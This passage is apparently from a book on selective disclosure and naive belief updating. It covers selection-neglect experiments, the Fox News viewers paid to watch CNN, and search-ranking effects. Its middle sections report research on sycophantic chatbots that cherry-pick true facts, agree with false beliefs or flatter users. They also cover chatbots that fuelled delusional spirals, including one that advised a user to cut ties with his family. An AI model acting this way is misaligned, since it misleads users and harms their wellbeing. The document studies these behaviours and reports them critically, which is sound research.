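Enke measures neglect on a scale where 0 means a full correction and 1 means ignoring the missing numbers. Across eight tasks, neglect averaged 0.49 among participants who saw the filtered numbers, while the control group's estimates were close to correct. The mistake reduced the average value of the filtered group's estimates to €6.33, compared with €10.32 for the control group.

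The average of 0.49 combines two kinds of people. Enke estimated the level of neglect that best fit each person's answers, using 224 participants from three versions of the experiment. About a third corrected fully or almost fully for the missing numbers, and 51 people, or 23 percent, ignored them completely or almost completely. The others fell in between or followed no steady rule. Among the 53 percent who were reasonably consistent from task to task, 87 percent either corrected fully or did not correct at all. The inconsistent participants also leaned toward neglect, by 0.35 on average.

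Lack of effort explains little of this neglect. Participants with better school grades and those who took longer showed less of it. But even if the extra time caused the improvement, participants would need about four more minutes per task to go from full neglect to full correction, and the average task took 48 seconds.

### Failing to notice what is missing

People might neglect the missing numbers because they cannot work out how to correct for them, or because they never think of them. Almost 80 percent of participants answered correctly when Enke asked them directly for the average of numbers known to be above (or below) 100. This suggests that most of them could have corrected for the missing numbers if they had thought of them.

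In another version of the experiment, without the filter, the computer drew eight numbers and showed four of them at random. Someone who saw four numbers averaging 120 should have counted the other four as 100 each and answered 110. Many participants averaged only the numbers they saw, and Enke found the same pattern of neglect as with the filter. They treated the sample as if it were everything, which is a cruder mistake than that of the naive learner, who still knows that a small fair sample can be unrepresentative.

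Enke then made the task harder without changing how to correct for the missing numbers. In these versions, every low number was a 70, so anyone who saw only high numbers knew exactly what was missing. Neglect averaged 0.13 when every high number was 130, and was 0.2 to 0.3 higher when the high numbers varied, as in 150, 104, 148 and 114. It fell by a similar amount when participants had two numbers to average instead of six. Participants who were busy with the arithmetic seem to have been less likely to consider the numbers they were not shown.

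When Enke added a hint to pay attention to the numbers the source had not shown, median neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.10 and average neglect from 0.50 to 0.30. The hint did not help everyone, so some participants probably struggled to correct for the missing numbers even when reminded of them.

Feedback did not reduce neglect in another group, who first completed six practice tasks and learned the true average and their earnings after every second one. The feedback may have been hard to interpret, because an estimate can also be wrong because of an unlucky draw. An earlier series of experiments, with 15 numbers instead of six, produced similar results. Participants in that series could also revise their estimates after seeing those of two others who had received the same information, but most kept their own.

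### Receivers who are too generous about silence

The information source in Enke's experiment was a computer following a fixed rule. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied senders who chose for themselves whether to report their information truthfully or withhold it, but could not lie. Their game tests unravelling, in which sceptical buyers force nearly every seller to disclose.

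Unravelling was incomplete. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told. An earlier version of the paper, *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, also reports that senders disclosed less often than the theory predicts.

If receivers judge silence slightly too generously, the unravelling stops. Suppose that quality is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 5, and that buyers value a silent seller's product at 2.5. Sellers with a quality of 1 or 2 then do better by staying silent, and the average quality of their products is only 1.5. If buyers valued silence at 1.5 instead, sellers with a quality of 2 would disclose it, and only those with a quality of 1 would stay silent.

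Jin and colleagues asked senders and receivers what they expected the other side to do. The senders' expectations were accurate on average and closely related to how much they withheld. Withholding therefore looks like a sensible response to generous receivers rather than a misunderstanding of the game. The receivers acted in line with their stated beliefs, so their choices reflected a misjudgement of what silence meant.

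Jin and colleagues report the lack of scepticism specifically for receivers who did not get repeated feedback, so feedback seems to have made a difference in this game, unlike in Enke's. One possible reason is that it told receivers directly what a silent sender was hiding, whereas Enke's participants learned that an estimate was wrong but had to work out for themselves that the missing numbers were the cause.

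People also neglect selection when nobody is trying to influence them. In *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024), participants made investment decisions after seeing how other people's investments had turned out. These records were selective because people invest only in projects that look promising, and rejected projects have no outcomes to observe. If 70 percent of the projects that others chose succeeded, a project they would have rejected presumably has a lower chance of success. Participants showed strong selection neglect, which made them too optimistic. The problem was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, probably because those investors avoided more of the bad projects, so the outcomes participants saw were better.

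### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

A news audience has a harder task than these participants, because no outlet publishes its rule for what to leave out. In September 2020, two months before the US presidential election, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of the conservative network Fox News to watch its rival CNN. They published the experiment in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025, but the figures here come from their 2022 working paper.

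Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight*, an interview with the two researchers, describes the design. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and very little CNN or MSNBC. They recruited 763 people from these households who were willing to watch another network for pay. They chose 304 at random and offered them $15 an hour to watch CNN for four weeks. The other 459 received no such offer. To earn the money, viewers had to pass quizzes about the programmes, and on average they answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly.

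According to the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, 92 percent of the participants identified as Republican, 95 percent were white, and their average age was 54. They reported watching Fox for 14 hours a week. Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, reports that the paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week.

Broockman and Kalla also compared what the two networks covered during the experiment. CNN aired 21,244 words on President Trump's failures to protect people from COVID-19, compared with 2,086 on Fox. It aired 10,251 words on how severe the disease was, compared with 709 on Fox. Fox concentrated on race and the protests after the police killing of George Floyd. But CNN was far less likely than Fox to cover Trump's part in getting Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain to normalise relations.

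Broockman and Kalla call this "partisan coverage filtering", meaning that a network decides what to report based on whether it helps the network's side. They do not claim that CNN was more objective than Fox. If a Democrat had been president, they would have paid CNN viewers to watch Fox.

#### What changed

Three days after the payments ended, Broockman and Kalla surveyed both groups. Compared with the unpaid group, the viewers who had been paid to watch CNN were

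- less likely to believe that Trump's campaign was taking significant precautions against COVID-19 at its rallies
- more likely to believe that other countries had controlled the virus better
- less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes, and more supportive of voting by post
- more inclined to rate COVID-19 as an important issue, relative to violence at protests.

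They also knew less of the information flattering to conservatives in stories that mainly Fox had covered, so watching CNN had partly replaced one incomplete set of facts with another.

Their political loyalties changed much less. Their rating of Trump fell by 3 points on a "feeling thermometer", a scale that usually runs from 0 to 100, and there was no detectable effect on their votes. Lempinen reports that their views on policing, climate change and race stayed largely the same, and that they trusted Trump less but did not trust his opponent, Joe Biden, any more than before.

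The viewers also became more likely, by 0.20 standard deviations, to disagree with the statement "If Donald Trump did something bad, Fox News would discuss it". This change is fairly small, but it concerns what a source would leave out, which a naive learner fails to consider. Their opinion of CNN did not improve, so they appear to have accepted some of its information without coming to like the network.

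The direction of these changes suggests that the viewers had not fully allowed for Fox's omissions. Viewers who already assumed that Fox was leaving out some bad news about Trump would have thought less of him after watching CNN only if the news was worse than they expected, and could have thought more of him if it was better. The paid viewers' opinions moved mostly in one direction. But this is weak evidence of naivety, because the news in a single month may have been unusually bad for Trump. The viewers may also have failed to allow fully for CNN's own selection.

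#### What remained

Two months later, most participants had stopped watching CNN, and their opinions had returned almost completely to where they started. The researchers found no statistically significant increase in CNN viewing after the experiment and little sign of a lasting change in Fox viewing.

Opinions can fade like this even if people forget nothing. Suppose the naive friend in the vaccine example spends four weeks with an advisor who favours "safe", then goes back to the one who favours "dangerous". If the vaccine is safe, the first advisor can show a reassuring headline on 84 percent of days, which moves the friend's log-odds toward "safe" by an average of 0.28 per day. The second moves them back by 0.11 per day, so it takes about ten weeks to undo the first advisor's effect. Forgetting, or a change in the news, could have the same effect on real viewers.

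#### Omission or framing?

The experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from facts that Fox had left out, because viewers who switched to CNN got different facts, wording and topics all at once. Mediaite's *What Happens To Fox News Viewers When They Are Paid to Watch* quotes the researchers naming three ways a network can influence its viewers: filtering what it covers, framing it, and making some topics seem more important than others.

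Omission probably mattered more for some beliefs than for others. CNN heavily covered the lack of precautions at Trump's rallies, so omission by Fox could plausibly explain what Fox viewers had believed about the rallies. Both networks covered voting by post, but Fox suggested it would increase the risk of fraud, while CNN was largely sympathetic. Framing or false claims could account for much of the change in viewers' beliefs about voting by post.

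The paid viewers were also free to keep watching Fox, and could have recorded its programmes for later. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of adding CNN and watching less Fox. To isolate omission, researchers would need to show people versions of the same broadcast that differed only in which stories they included. PoliSciData's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the published paper, reports that viewers learned and moderated their views on the topics that CNN covered. This suggests that the content of the coverage mattered, but content includes facts and framing.

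### How many people are naive?

In Enke's experiment, which gives the clearest numbers, about 23 percent of participants almost completely ignored the missing information. That is a reasonable lower estimate of how many people are at least as naive as the naive learner. About two-thirds did not fully correct for the missing information, but that is too high for an upper estimate, because 20 percent of the control group also deviated from the correct rule when nothing was missing. The filter therefore seems to have misled roughly half of the participants.

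These shares depend on the situation. Neglect almost disappeared when the arithmetic was easy, and a one-line hint removed much of it. People who know that an advisor may have a motive can become suspicious without a hint, as Kamijo and colleagues' guessers did, though their suspicion was poorly aimed. News readers are probably worse off than Enke's participants in one respect, since they don't know how the source chooses what to report or how much it leaves out. But they may have strong opinions about which outlets to distrust, which an experiment with random numbers does not capture.

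The population is split rather than uniformly half-naive, and this changes how the advisor affects beliefs. If everyone in the vaccine example corrected halfway, by averaging the naive and informed changes in log-odds, the advisor who favours "dangerous" would have almost no systematic effect on their beliefs, which would rise and fall with chance differences in the headlines. With a split like Enke's, and with everyone knowing the advisor's rule, the same headlines would typically make fully naive people nearly certain that the vaccine is dangerous and people who fully correct nearly certain that it is safe.

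## What happens when a chatbot picks the true facts that please the user?

A chatbot that picks true facts to please its user can turn a passing doubt into a firm false belief, though it does this to fewer people than a chatbot that makes facts up. A sycophantic chatbot, which tends to agree with what the user has said, pushes each user toward their own latest opinion, whereas the advisor who favours "dangerous" pushes every listener the same way.

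A sycophantic chatbot can flatter users, falsely agree with them or make a one-sided choice of true facts, and only the last is selective disclosure. Chandra and colleagues built their model partly to find out whether true facts alone can do harm. They were responding to reports of "delusional spiraling", in which people become convinced of outlandish ideas over long conversations with a chatbot. A support group called the Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases. One involved Eugene Torres, an accountant who began by using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe.

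### One round of conversation

The model uses the two headlines from the vaccine example, and each round has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion, either "dangerous" or "safe". A user who is 70 percent sure of the danger says "dangerous" with a probability of 70 percent.
2. The chatbot finds two headlines, each with a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth. It has no other information about the vaccine.
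3. The chatbot reports one headline. With probability π, it gives the reply that best supports the opinion the user has just stated. Otherwise it picks one of the two headlines at random.
4. The user updates by Bayes's rule, and the next round begins.

When replying sycophantically, a fabricating chatbot can misreport a headline, but a factual one must choose between the two real headlines. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. The vaccine was always safe, and users began by thinking it equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A conversation counted as a failure if the user ever became at least 99 percent sure that the vaccine was dangerous, even if they later became less sure.

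### Users who suspect nothing

Naive users rarely fail with an impartial chatbot, but half of them fail with one that always fabricates. The fabricating chatbot gives them no information about the real vaccine, so the opinion a user happens to voice first tends to determine what they end up believing. Even at π = 0.1, the failure rate is significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made up headlines at random, regardless of the user's opinion. This misled some users too, but significantly fewer at every value of π above zero. Made-up headlines mislead more users when they support the user's opinion, because each one makes the user more likely to repeat that opinion and receive another headline supporting it.

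The factual chatbot misled fewer naive users, but its failure rate also rose with π and was already significantly above the impartial level at π = 0.1. If π is 1 and the vaccine is safe, a user who says "dangerous" gets an alarming headline 64 percent of the time, and a user who says "safe" gets one only 16 percent of the time. For a user whose belief in the danger is *q*, the overall chance of an alarming headline is therefore

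0.64*q* + 0.16(1 − *q*) = 0.16 + 0.48*q*.

This exceeds one half when *q* is above 71 percent. Users tend to drift toward the truth if they are below that point and toward certainty in the danger if they are above it. Seeing three more alarming headlines than reassuring ones is enough to move a user from 50 percent to 77 percent. The table shows how this tipping point depends on π, along with the share of naive users who would eventually fail if conversations had no time limit. Failure rates over 100 rounds would be somewhat lower.

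| Share of sycophantic replies (π) | Belief in the danger at which the drift reverses | Naive users who ever become 99% sure of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0.8% |
| 50% | 92% | 6% |
| 100% | 71% | 15% |

There is no tipping point if π is below 5/12, the same threshold as for the advisor who favours "dangerous" on only some mornings. A run of bad luck will still make some users sure of the danger, but further headlines will tend to make them less sure.

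Unlike that advisor, the chatbot is not promoting a particular conclusion. Its selection of headlines traps some users but leads others to the truth faster than an impartial source would, because a user who says "safe" gets a reassuring headline 84 percent of the time. The user's first guesses and the first few headlines determine which of these happens.

### Users who know about sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues then gave users full knowledge of how the chatbot works except the value of π. These informed users start out thinking every value is equally likely and use the replies to estimate both π and the vaccine's safety.

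| | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricating chatbot | Failures rise with π, up to 50% | Far fewer failures; above the impartial level for π from 0.1 to 0.5, then declining from 0.6 |
| Factual chatbot | Failures rise with π but are less common | Far fewer failures; rising with π and above the impartial level from 0.2 |

Failures among informed users have to be rare, because an informed user who becomes 99 percent sure must be right at least 99 times out of 100. So, averaged over all values of π, at most one user in 99 can ever become that sure of the danger when the vaccine is safe. An impartial chatbot misleads 0.8 percent of users this way by bad luck alone, so sycophancy can't add much on average. Chandra and colleagues still consider small increases dangerous because so many people use chatbots. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who pointed out that 0.1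 percent of a billion users is a million people.

For informed users, the factual chatbot was more misleading than the fabricating one. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because selection among true facts is harder to detect. If a user says "safe" and "dangerous" equally often, an impartial chatbot's headline will match the stated opinion 50 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for a factual chatbot that always selects and 100 percent for one that always fabricates. An impartial chatbot would agree ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts, so an informed user soon recognises constant fabrication and stops paying attention. The factual chatbot's headlines still contain some information about the vaccine, so the user is right to keep listening, but an unlucky run of headlines can still mislead them.

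Informed users can also become less able to detect the selection as they grow more confident. As long as they voice both opinions, they can compare the replies. Averaged over the two opinions, 40 percent of the headlines are alarming if the vaccine is safe and 60 percent if it is dangerous, whatever the value of π. But a user who is nearly sure the vaccine is dangerous hardly ever says "safe", so they see almost only the replies to "dangerous". Like the friend with a single advisor, they can't tell heavy selection about a safe vaccine from light selection about a dangerous one.

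This doesn't make fabrication preferable. An informed user of a chatbot that nearly always fabricates learns almost nothing and stays close to even odds, but this outcome doesn't count as a failure in the simulation.

Real users who suspect sycophancy may respond less sensibly than these. According to Chandra and colleagues, Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both eventually suspected that their chatbots were sycophantic but continued to spiral. In other studies they cite, some people who noticed the sycophancy became sceptical, while others accepted or even liked it.

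### Other sources of information

In this model, the chatbot is the user's only source, which exaggerates the risk for anyone who also reads the news or talks to friends. Suppose a naive user reads one headline from an impartial source after each reply from a factual chatbot that always selects facts to please the user. The tipping point rises from 71 to 92 percent. With two impartial headlines per reply, it disappears, and even a user who is almost sure of the danger will drift back toward the truth. But people in a spiral may have fewer other sources than most people do. Torres, for example, cut ties with his family on his chatbot's advice.

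Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. Let H be the user's log-odds in favour of the false view. For a user with no initial leaning, H changes at the rate

*a*H − 2*r* sinh H.

The first term is the feedback, where *a* is the chatbot's tendency to echo the user multiplied by the user's liking for flattery. The second term is the user's tendency to return to an undecided state, and *r* is the strength of that tendency. The user becomes undecided again if *a* is below 2*r* and settles at one of two extremes if *a* is above 2*r*.

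A chatbot that cherry-picks true evidence reinforces the user's belief, and gives it stronger support as it grows. Ghosh and colleagues find that making a chatbot use more trustworthy sources works against fabrication but is less effective against cherry-picking, because the chatbot still chooses what to take from them. Strong enough genuine evidence from outside can reverse the belief. The researchers chose these equations for how they behave and did not estimate them from real conversations, so the threshold can't be used to determine how much sycophancy is safe.

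### Examples made to fit the user's theory

Chandra and colleagues' chatbot is limited to the day's headlines. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a chatbot that can offer whatever examples would be typical if the user were right. The user mistakes these examples for a fair sample of the world.

Let p(h) be the user's belief in a hypothesis h, and let p(d|h) be the probability of seeing an example d if h is true. The user states a hypothesis h\* with probability p(h\*), and the chatbot draws an example from p(d|h\*). Among many users with the same beliefs, each example d therefore appears with probability

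Σ p(d|h\*) × p(h\*),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. Bayes's rule says that the new belief in h is p(d|h) × p(h) divided by this same sum. To find the average new belief, one multiplies the new belief after each example by the probability of that example and adds up the results. The two sums cancel, which leaves p(h), the belief the users started with.

In the vaccine example, some users start out 60 percent sure that the vaccine is dangerous. Of these users, 60 percent say "dangerous" and see an alarming headline with probability 3/5, while 40 percent say "safe" and see one with probability 2/5. Overall, 52 percent see an alarming headline and become 69 percent sure of the danger. The other 48 percent see a reassuring headline and drop to 50 percent, so the group's average confidence is still 60 percent.

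But individual users move away from 60 percent. Each reply makes a user more likely to repeat the opinion it supports, and over time each user becomes nearly certain of one answer or the other. Of those who start at even odds, half become sure that the vaccine is dangerous and half that it is safe, regardless of the truth. They become sure about as quickly as people learning from an impartial source. Those people's beliefs also average out to the starting belief, but the ones who become nearly certain are nearly always right, whereas a chatbot user's certainty is no evidence of being right.

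A chatbot can produce this result without fabricating anything. If the vaccine is safe, a chatbot that chooses between two headlines can make anywhere from 16 to 64 percent of those it shows alarming. It could therefore show alarming headlines 60 percent of the time to users who say "dangerous" and 40 percent of the time to users who say "safe", as the argument requires. This would mislead half of the naive users. A chatbot that pleased everyone as often as it could would mislead 15 percent, because it would also show more reassuring headlines to users who say "safe", which would keep many of them from ever becoming convinced of the danger.

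The result depends on users voicing each opinion in proportion to how much they believe it. If users who were 60 percent sure of the danger always said "dangerous", their average belief would rise to about 62 percent after one reply, and sycophancy would push the whole group toward the view it already favored.

### The 2-4-6 experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction with a modified version of a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason. Wason told participants that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule, which they tried to work out by suggesting other sequences and learning whether these followed it. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Most people first thought of something narrower, such as even numbers increasing by two, and tested sequences that fitted it, like 8-10-12. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports that only six of the 29 participants got the rule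 right on their first attempt, although 21 eventually did.

In the new version, a chatbot chose the sequences and the rule was "all three numbers must be even". The 557 participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The chatbot then showed them a new sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in total. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and Batista and Griffiths varied its instructions.

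| Sequences shown by the chatbot | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Even numbers that contradicted the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Even numbers that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Whatever the unmodified chatbot chose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

A fifth version of the chatbot had instructions to praise participants' thinking but none about which sequences to show, and 11.8 percent of the participants who used it found the rule.

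A sequence that fits a narrow guess can seem like strong evidence for it. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 20, the true rule is any three different even numbers, and a participant guesses even numbers increasing by two. The true rule allows 720 sequences, but the guess allows only eight. If the participant thinks the chatbot is picking at random from the sequences the rule allows, seeing 8-10-12 multiplies the odds of the guess over the true rule by 90. A sequence such as 14-2-10 would rule out the guess, but a chatbot that picks sequences to confirm the guess never shows it.

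The clearest result is that participants found the rule far more often with random sequences than with the unmodified chatbot. The difference is too large to be a coincidence, although Batista and Griffiths had not listed this comparison among their main predictions in advance. Of the participants who saw random sequences, 16.1 percent left early without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 percent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Even if a sixth of the random group had left without finding the rule, its true success rate would be about 25 percent, still four times the rate with the unmodified chatbot.

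The evidence for some of the main predictions is weaker. Participants whose guesses the chatbot confirmed found the rule less often than those whose guesses it contradicted (8.4 against 14.1 percent), but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants who used the unmodified chatbot also found the rule less often than the contradicted group, but that difference was barely significant, and only in a one-sided test.

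Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the unmodified chatbot was equivalent to the confirming one. Users of the two chatbots did not differ significantly in discovery or confidence, but for discovery the test treated any gap of less than 11.9 percentage points as equivalent. That margin is wider than either group's success rate, so the result is weak evidence that the chatbots were equivalent.

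The differences in confidence are much clearer. Participants became more confident when the chatbot confirmed their guesses and less confident when it contradicted them, even among those who never found the rule. With the unmodified chatbot, 94 percent of participants ended up with a wrong answer, yet average confidence rose. Random sequences sharply reduced confidence, which was reasonable because most of that group had not found the rule either.

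The experiment shows that a chatbot's choice of true examples can make people more confident in a wrong answer within minutes. But it covered only three rounds with one model, on a puzzle nobody had an opinion about beforehand, so it can't show whether months of conversation would do the same to a belief that matters to them.

### A larger experiment with the opposite result

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested chatbots on 30 kinds of decision, such as how much to invest, how much to give to a stranger and how much tax someone owes. In March 2026, about 1,500 American participants read about a decision, said which way they were leaning, and then either decided at once or first discussed it for about three minutes with a chatbot (GPT-4o or GPT-5.2).

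The chatbots were selective, and 62 percent of the arguments they raised supported the participant's leaning. As a rough comparison, a factual chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model would agree with an undecided user that often if half of its replies were sycophantic.

But the conversations brought people's choices closer together. Without a chatbot, participants who leaned in opposite directions made choices about one standard deviation apart, and the conversations reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82 percent had expected the gap to grow. On tasks with a correct answer, participants also made smaller errors after talking to the ordinary chatbot.

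When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to make participants feel confident about their leaning, the share of supporting arguments rose to 77 percent and the gap was about the same as with no chatbot. Sycophancy pushed people apart, but not by enough to outweigh what they learned. Participants also became more certain of their choices, and the more sycophantic chatbot raised their certainty further than the ordinary one did on questions of preference or opinion.

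The explanation that Conlon and Schwardmann favour is that people expect chatbots to agree with them and discount the agreement. In their model, two users start with different opinions, and the chatbot knows something about the right answer but shifts its advice toward each user's view. The gap between the users changes by

*w* × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − initial gap],

where *w* is the weight that users give to the advice. If users expect the right amount of slant, the advice always narrows the gap. It widens the gap only if the slant exceeds what they expect by more than half of the initial difference. In line with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often.

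This result doesn't refute the spiral models, because the experiment didn't test their main mechanism. Participants discussed each decision only once, so they couldn't bring an opinion that the chatbot had strengthened into another conversation about it. Conlon and Schwardmann add that sycophancy might have stronger effects on questions tied to a person's identity. But the experiment shows that a one-sided choice of arguments can leave people better informed than no advice would.

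### Chatbots in late 2026

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models released up to September 2026, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three-quarters were less one-sided than the ordinary chatbots in the experiment. One-sidedness has shown no significant trend since 2024.

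Most other tests measure whether a chatbot will agree with something false, so they test for fabrication rather than selection. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had an AI play a mistaken user who argued with a chatbot for up to 25 turns. The test counted a chatbot as giving in once it stated the user's false belief as fact.

| Model | Gave in within 5 turns | Gave in within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
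| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

These figures include a few cases in which the model didn't know the right answer to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge of the conversations, which could have affected its own score. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, that reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 percent of the turns in which the model gave in.

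Such relentless arguing is unusual in real conversations. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) used milder and more varied pressure over five replies. One criterion was whether the chatbot held evidence for and against the user's view to the same standard. The eight models tested either drifted toward sycophancy or, when told to put accuracy first, became cold and dismissive.

Some agreement with users is reasonable, because a user's opinion can be evidence. To account for this, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, compared how far a model's judgment shifts when the user holds an opinion with how far it shifts when an unnamed third person holds it. They still found sycophantic shifts in several models. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that models defer to users because they give too much weight to any claim in the conversation, rather than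 because they seek approval. If so, training a model to resist its users could also make it worse at accepting valid corrections.

Users' checking habits may also contribute. Cheng and Reshidi show in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) that if people check surprising answers much more often than expected ones, a company that wants its model to look reliable does best by moving some answers toward what users already believe.

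Chat records from real delusional spirals suggest that chatbots and users reinforce each other. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chats of 19 people, many of whom had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the messages much better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot's replies, while the chatbot had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on users. The chatbot's earlier statements did the most to keep a delusion going. The evidence is limited because most participants came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, and because patterns over time can't prove causation.

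These chatbots did much more than select facts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that they attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5 percent of their messages. In one case, a chatbot described an idea as the kind of thing that becomes worth billions. When users brought up evidence against a delusion, the chatbots sometimes dismissed it.

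## Do search rankings and feeds shift beliefs, and do the shifts last?

Search rankings and social feeds can both shift people's opinions, but there is little direct evidence about how long the shifts last. The search experiments took minutes. A seven-week experiment on X (formerly Twitter) suggests that a feed can have a lasting influence by changing whom people follow.

A search engine gives users more freedom than the chatbots in the spiral models, because it lists many items and lets them open any of them. It can still select what they read through its ranking, because most people read only the items near the top.

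### The search engine manipulation effect

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson (2015) studied undecided voters and coined the term "search engine manipulation effect" for the shift in opinion that biased search rankings cause. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, used the same design for three other questions: whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. Their 1,137 American participants had no strong opinion on the question they were given. The procedure had three steps.

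1. Participants read a short summary of each side and said which one they favoured.
2. They searched for up to 15 minutes on Kadoodle, an imitation of Google that listed 30 real web pages, six at a time.
3. They answered the same questions again.

Five reviewers had rated beforehand how far each page favoured either side. In the AI experiment, one group saw the pages ranked from most to least favourable to AI, a second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw pages from the two sides alternate. Everyone could open all 30 pages, so the groups differed only in the ranking.

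Epstein and Li report the percentage increase in the number of people who chose the side their ranking favoured. In the experiment on AI, this number rose from 124 to 155 of the 246 people who saw a biased ranking, an increase of 25.0 percent. The share of the group rose from 50 to 63 percent, a net change of about one person in eight. The number rose by 30.9 percent for fracking and 17.8 percent for sexual orientation.

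About 38 percent of those who saw a biased ranking in the AI experiment noticed the bias. Epstein and Robertson had found that they could mask such bias by moving a result that favoured the other candidate near the top of the list. According to Epstein and Li, masking can prevent anyone from noticing the bias, and people who do notice it are not necessarily protected. In a 2015 experiment with more than 2,000 participants, the 8.6 percent who recognised the bias shifted further toward the favoured candidate, on average, than those who did not.

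Epstein and Li suggest that people may trust what computers produce too much. But the people who noticed the bias may have read more of the results, and so taken in more one-sided material. The experiment didn't randomly assign who noticed the bias, so it can't show that noticing makes people easier to steer. An informed learner also has to know how much to discount the results. Spotting a bias may give little idea of how much is missing, though an explicit alert might give more.

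### Three searches in a row

Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025), in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, tested whether the effect grows with repeated exposure to the same bias. In May 2016, they recruited Americans who had not yet decided how to vote in that year's presidential election. Some searched once for information about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and others searched three times, with rankings that favoured the same candidate each time. Epstein and colleagues ran similar experiments in 2024 with imitations of Twitter and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, using two Australian politicians whom the American participants hardly knew. The table shows the increase in the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate, always compared with the number before the first exposure.

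| Simulated platform | After one exposure | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Clinton and Trump) | 14.3% | 20.2% | 22.6% |
| Twitter (Australian politicians) | 49.7% | 61.8% | 69.1% |
| Alexa (Australian politicians) | 72.1% | 91.2% | 98.6% |

The Google experiment is the closest of the three to selective disclosure, because it used only real web pages. The Twitter experiment inserted negative news alerts about one of the candidates. At least one of these alerts reported the same bad news about whichever candidate the group was supposed to turn against, which a source that passes on only true items couldn't do.

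In the Google experiment, each search shifted beliefs less than the one before. A naive learner's log-odds would move by the same amount with each equally informative batch of evidence, so the pattern could mean that people become harder to persuade. But the later searches also offered fewer new pages, and people spent less time on them, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. The first list contained 30 new pages, the second 20 and the third ten, and the average search time fell from 7.3 minutes to 6.7 and then 5.1.

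In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, Wang and Liu (2024) independently found a similar pattern. Their 1,321 participants, who already had opinions on questions such as whether zoos should exist, made three searches with various combinations of biased and balanced results. Most of the change in their attitudes came during the first search, although some people still changed their minds during the second or third.

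The repeated-search experiment is the closest test of steering by search results over time, but its three searches took only about 19 minutes in total. Epstein and colleagues say their findings don't show how long the effects last, so people whose views had shifted by the third search may have shifted back by the next morning.

### Undecided people with one source

Biased search rankings shift opinions much more when people know little about the candidates. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022), Americans searched for information about Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the main candidates in Australia's 2010 election. Biased rankings alone increased support for the favoured candidate by 44.1 percent. A single search about Clinton and Trump, whom participants knew well, increased it by 11.5 percent in one group and 14.3 percent in another.

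These experiments also screened out people who were likely to have settled views. This is reasonable for studying close elections, where undecided voters can determine the result, but the percentages do not apply to the whole electorate. They can also make the shifts sound larger than they are. The 25 percent increase in the AI experiment was a change of 13 percentage points, and one critic cited in the 2025 paper considers the percentage increase in supporters a poor measure of impact.

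Another criticism is that voters have many other sources, which could easily outweigh a biased search engine. Participants in the experiments had only the simulator and the short biographies or summaries they read first. In the vaccine example, two impartial headlines a day would be enough to outweigh the advisor who favours "dangerous". But other sources help only if they do not share the bias. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* reports that the effects of three simulated platforms added up when all three were biased in the same direction.

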